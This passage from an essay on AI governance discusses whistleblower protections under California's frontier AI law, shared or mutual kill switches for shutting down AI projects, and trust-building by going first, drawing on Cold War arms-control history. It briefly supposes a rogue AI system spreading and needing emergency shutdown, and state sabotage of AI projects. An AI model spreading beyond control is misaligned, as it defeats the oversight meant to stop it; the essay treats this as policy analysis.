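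Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors miss. Western leaders acted on the Soviet programme only after Pasechnik had fled the country, and according to the State Department, Russia has since made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. American law is moving toward protecting whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a catastrophic danger. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. But the California law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer who discovered a sabotage plan that the federal government had approved might have no protection under the law, and would risk prosecution if the plan was classified.

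Governments could also share control of any system able to shut down AI projects. Baker and colleagues suggested requiring joint approval for shutdowns, and Plan A proposes mutual kill switches, but neither idea has been put into practice. Shared control would make an official off switch less frightening, but it would not reveal whether a government also had a secret one. The parties might also fail to agree in an emergency, when a rogue system was spreading and they needed to act quickly. Countries without a vote would see the arrangement much as China saw the test ban, because two great powers could jointly turn off everyone's AI.

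Whoever proposes a rule could rebuild trust most convincingly by following it first. The Baruch Plan would instead have had the Americans disarm last. Amodei's proposed laws would bind American companies before any deal with China, but Trump's opposition to slowing down makes it unlikely that the United States will go first.

There is some historical reason for caution about going first. In November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons, more than two years before the treaty banning them, and promised to destroy the American stockpile. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme. When its inspectors visited the old American sites in December 1991, they saw derelict weapons-filling lines and decaying storage bunkers, and claimed that the United States was keeping the capability in reserve.

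Kennedy's pledge in 1963 carried less risk because it concerned explosions that everyone could detect, and he could have resumed testing if another country had tested in the atmosphere. A government could similarly stop building the largest data centres for as long as its rival did the same, and each could monitor the other's construction sites by satellite. But a pause in construction would leave existing chips running, so anyone already preparing an attack could continue.
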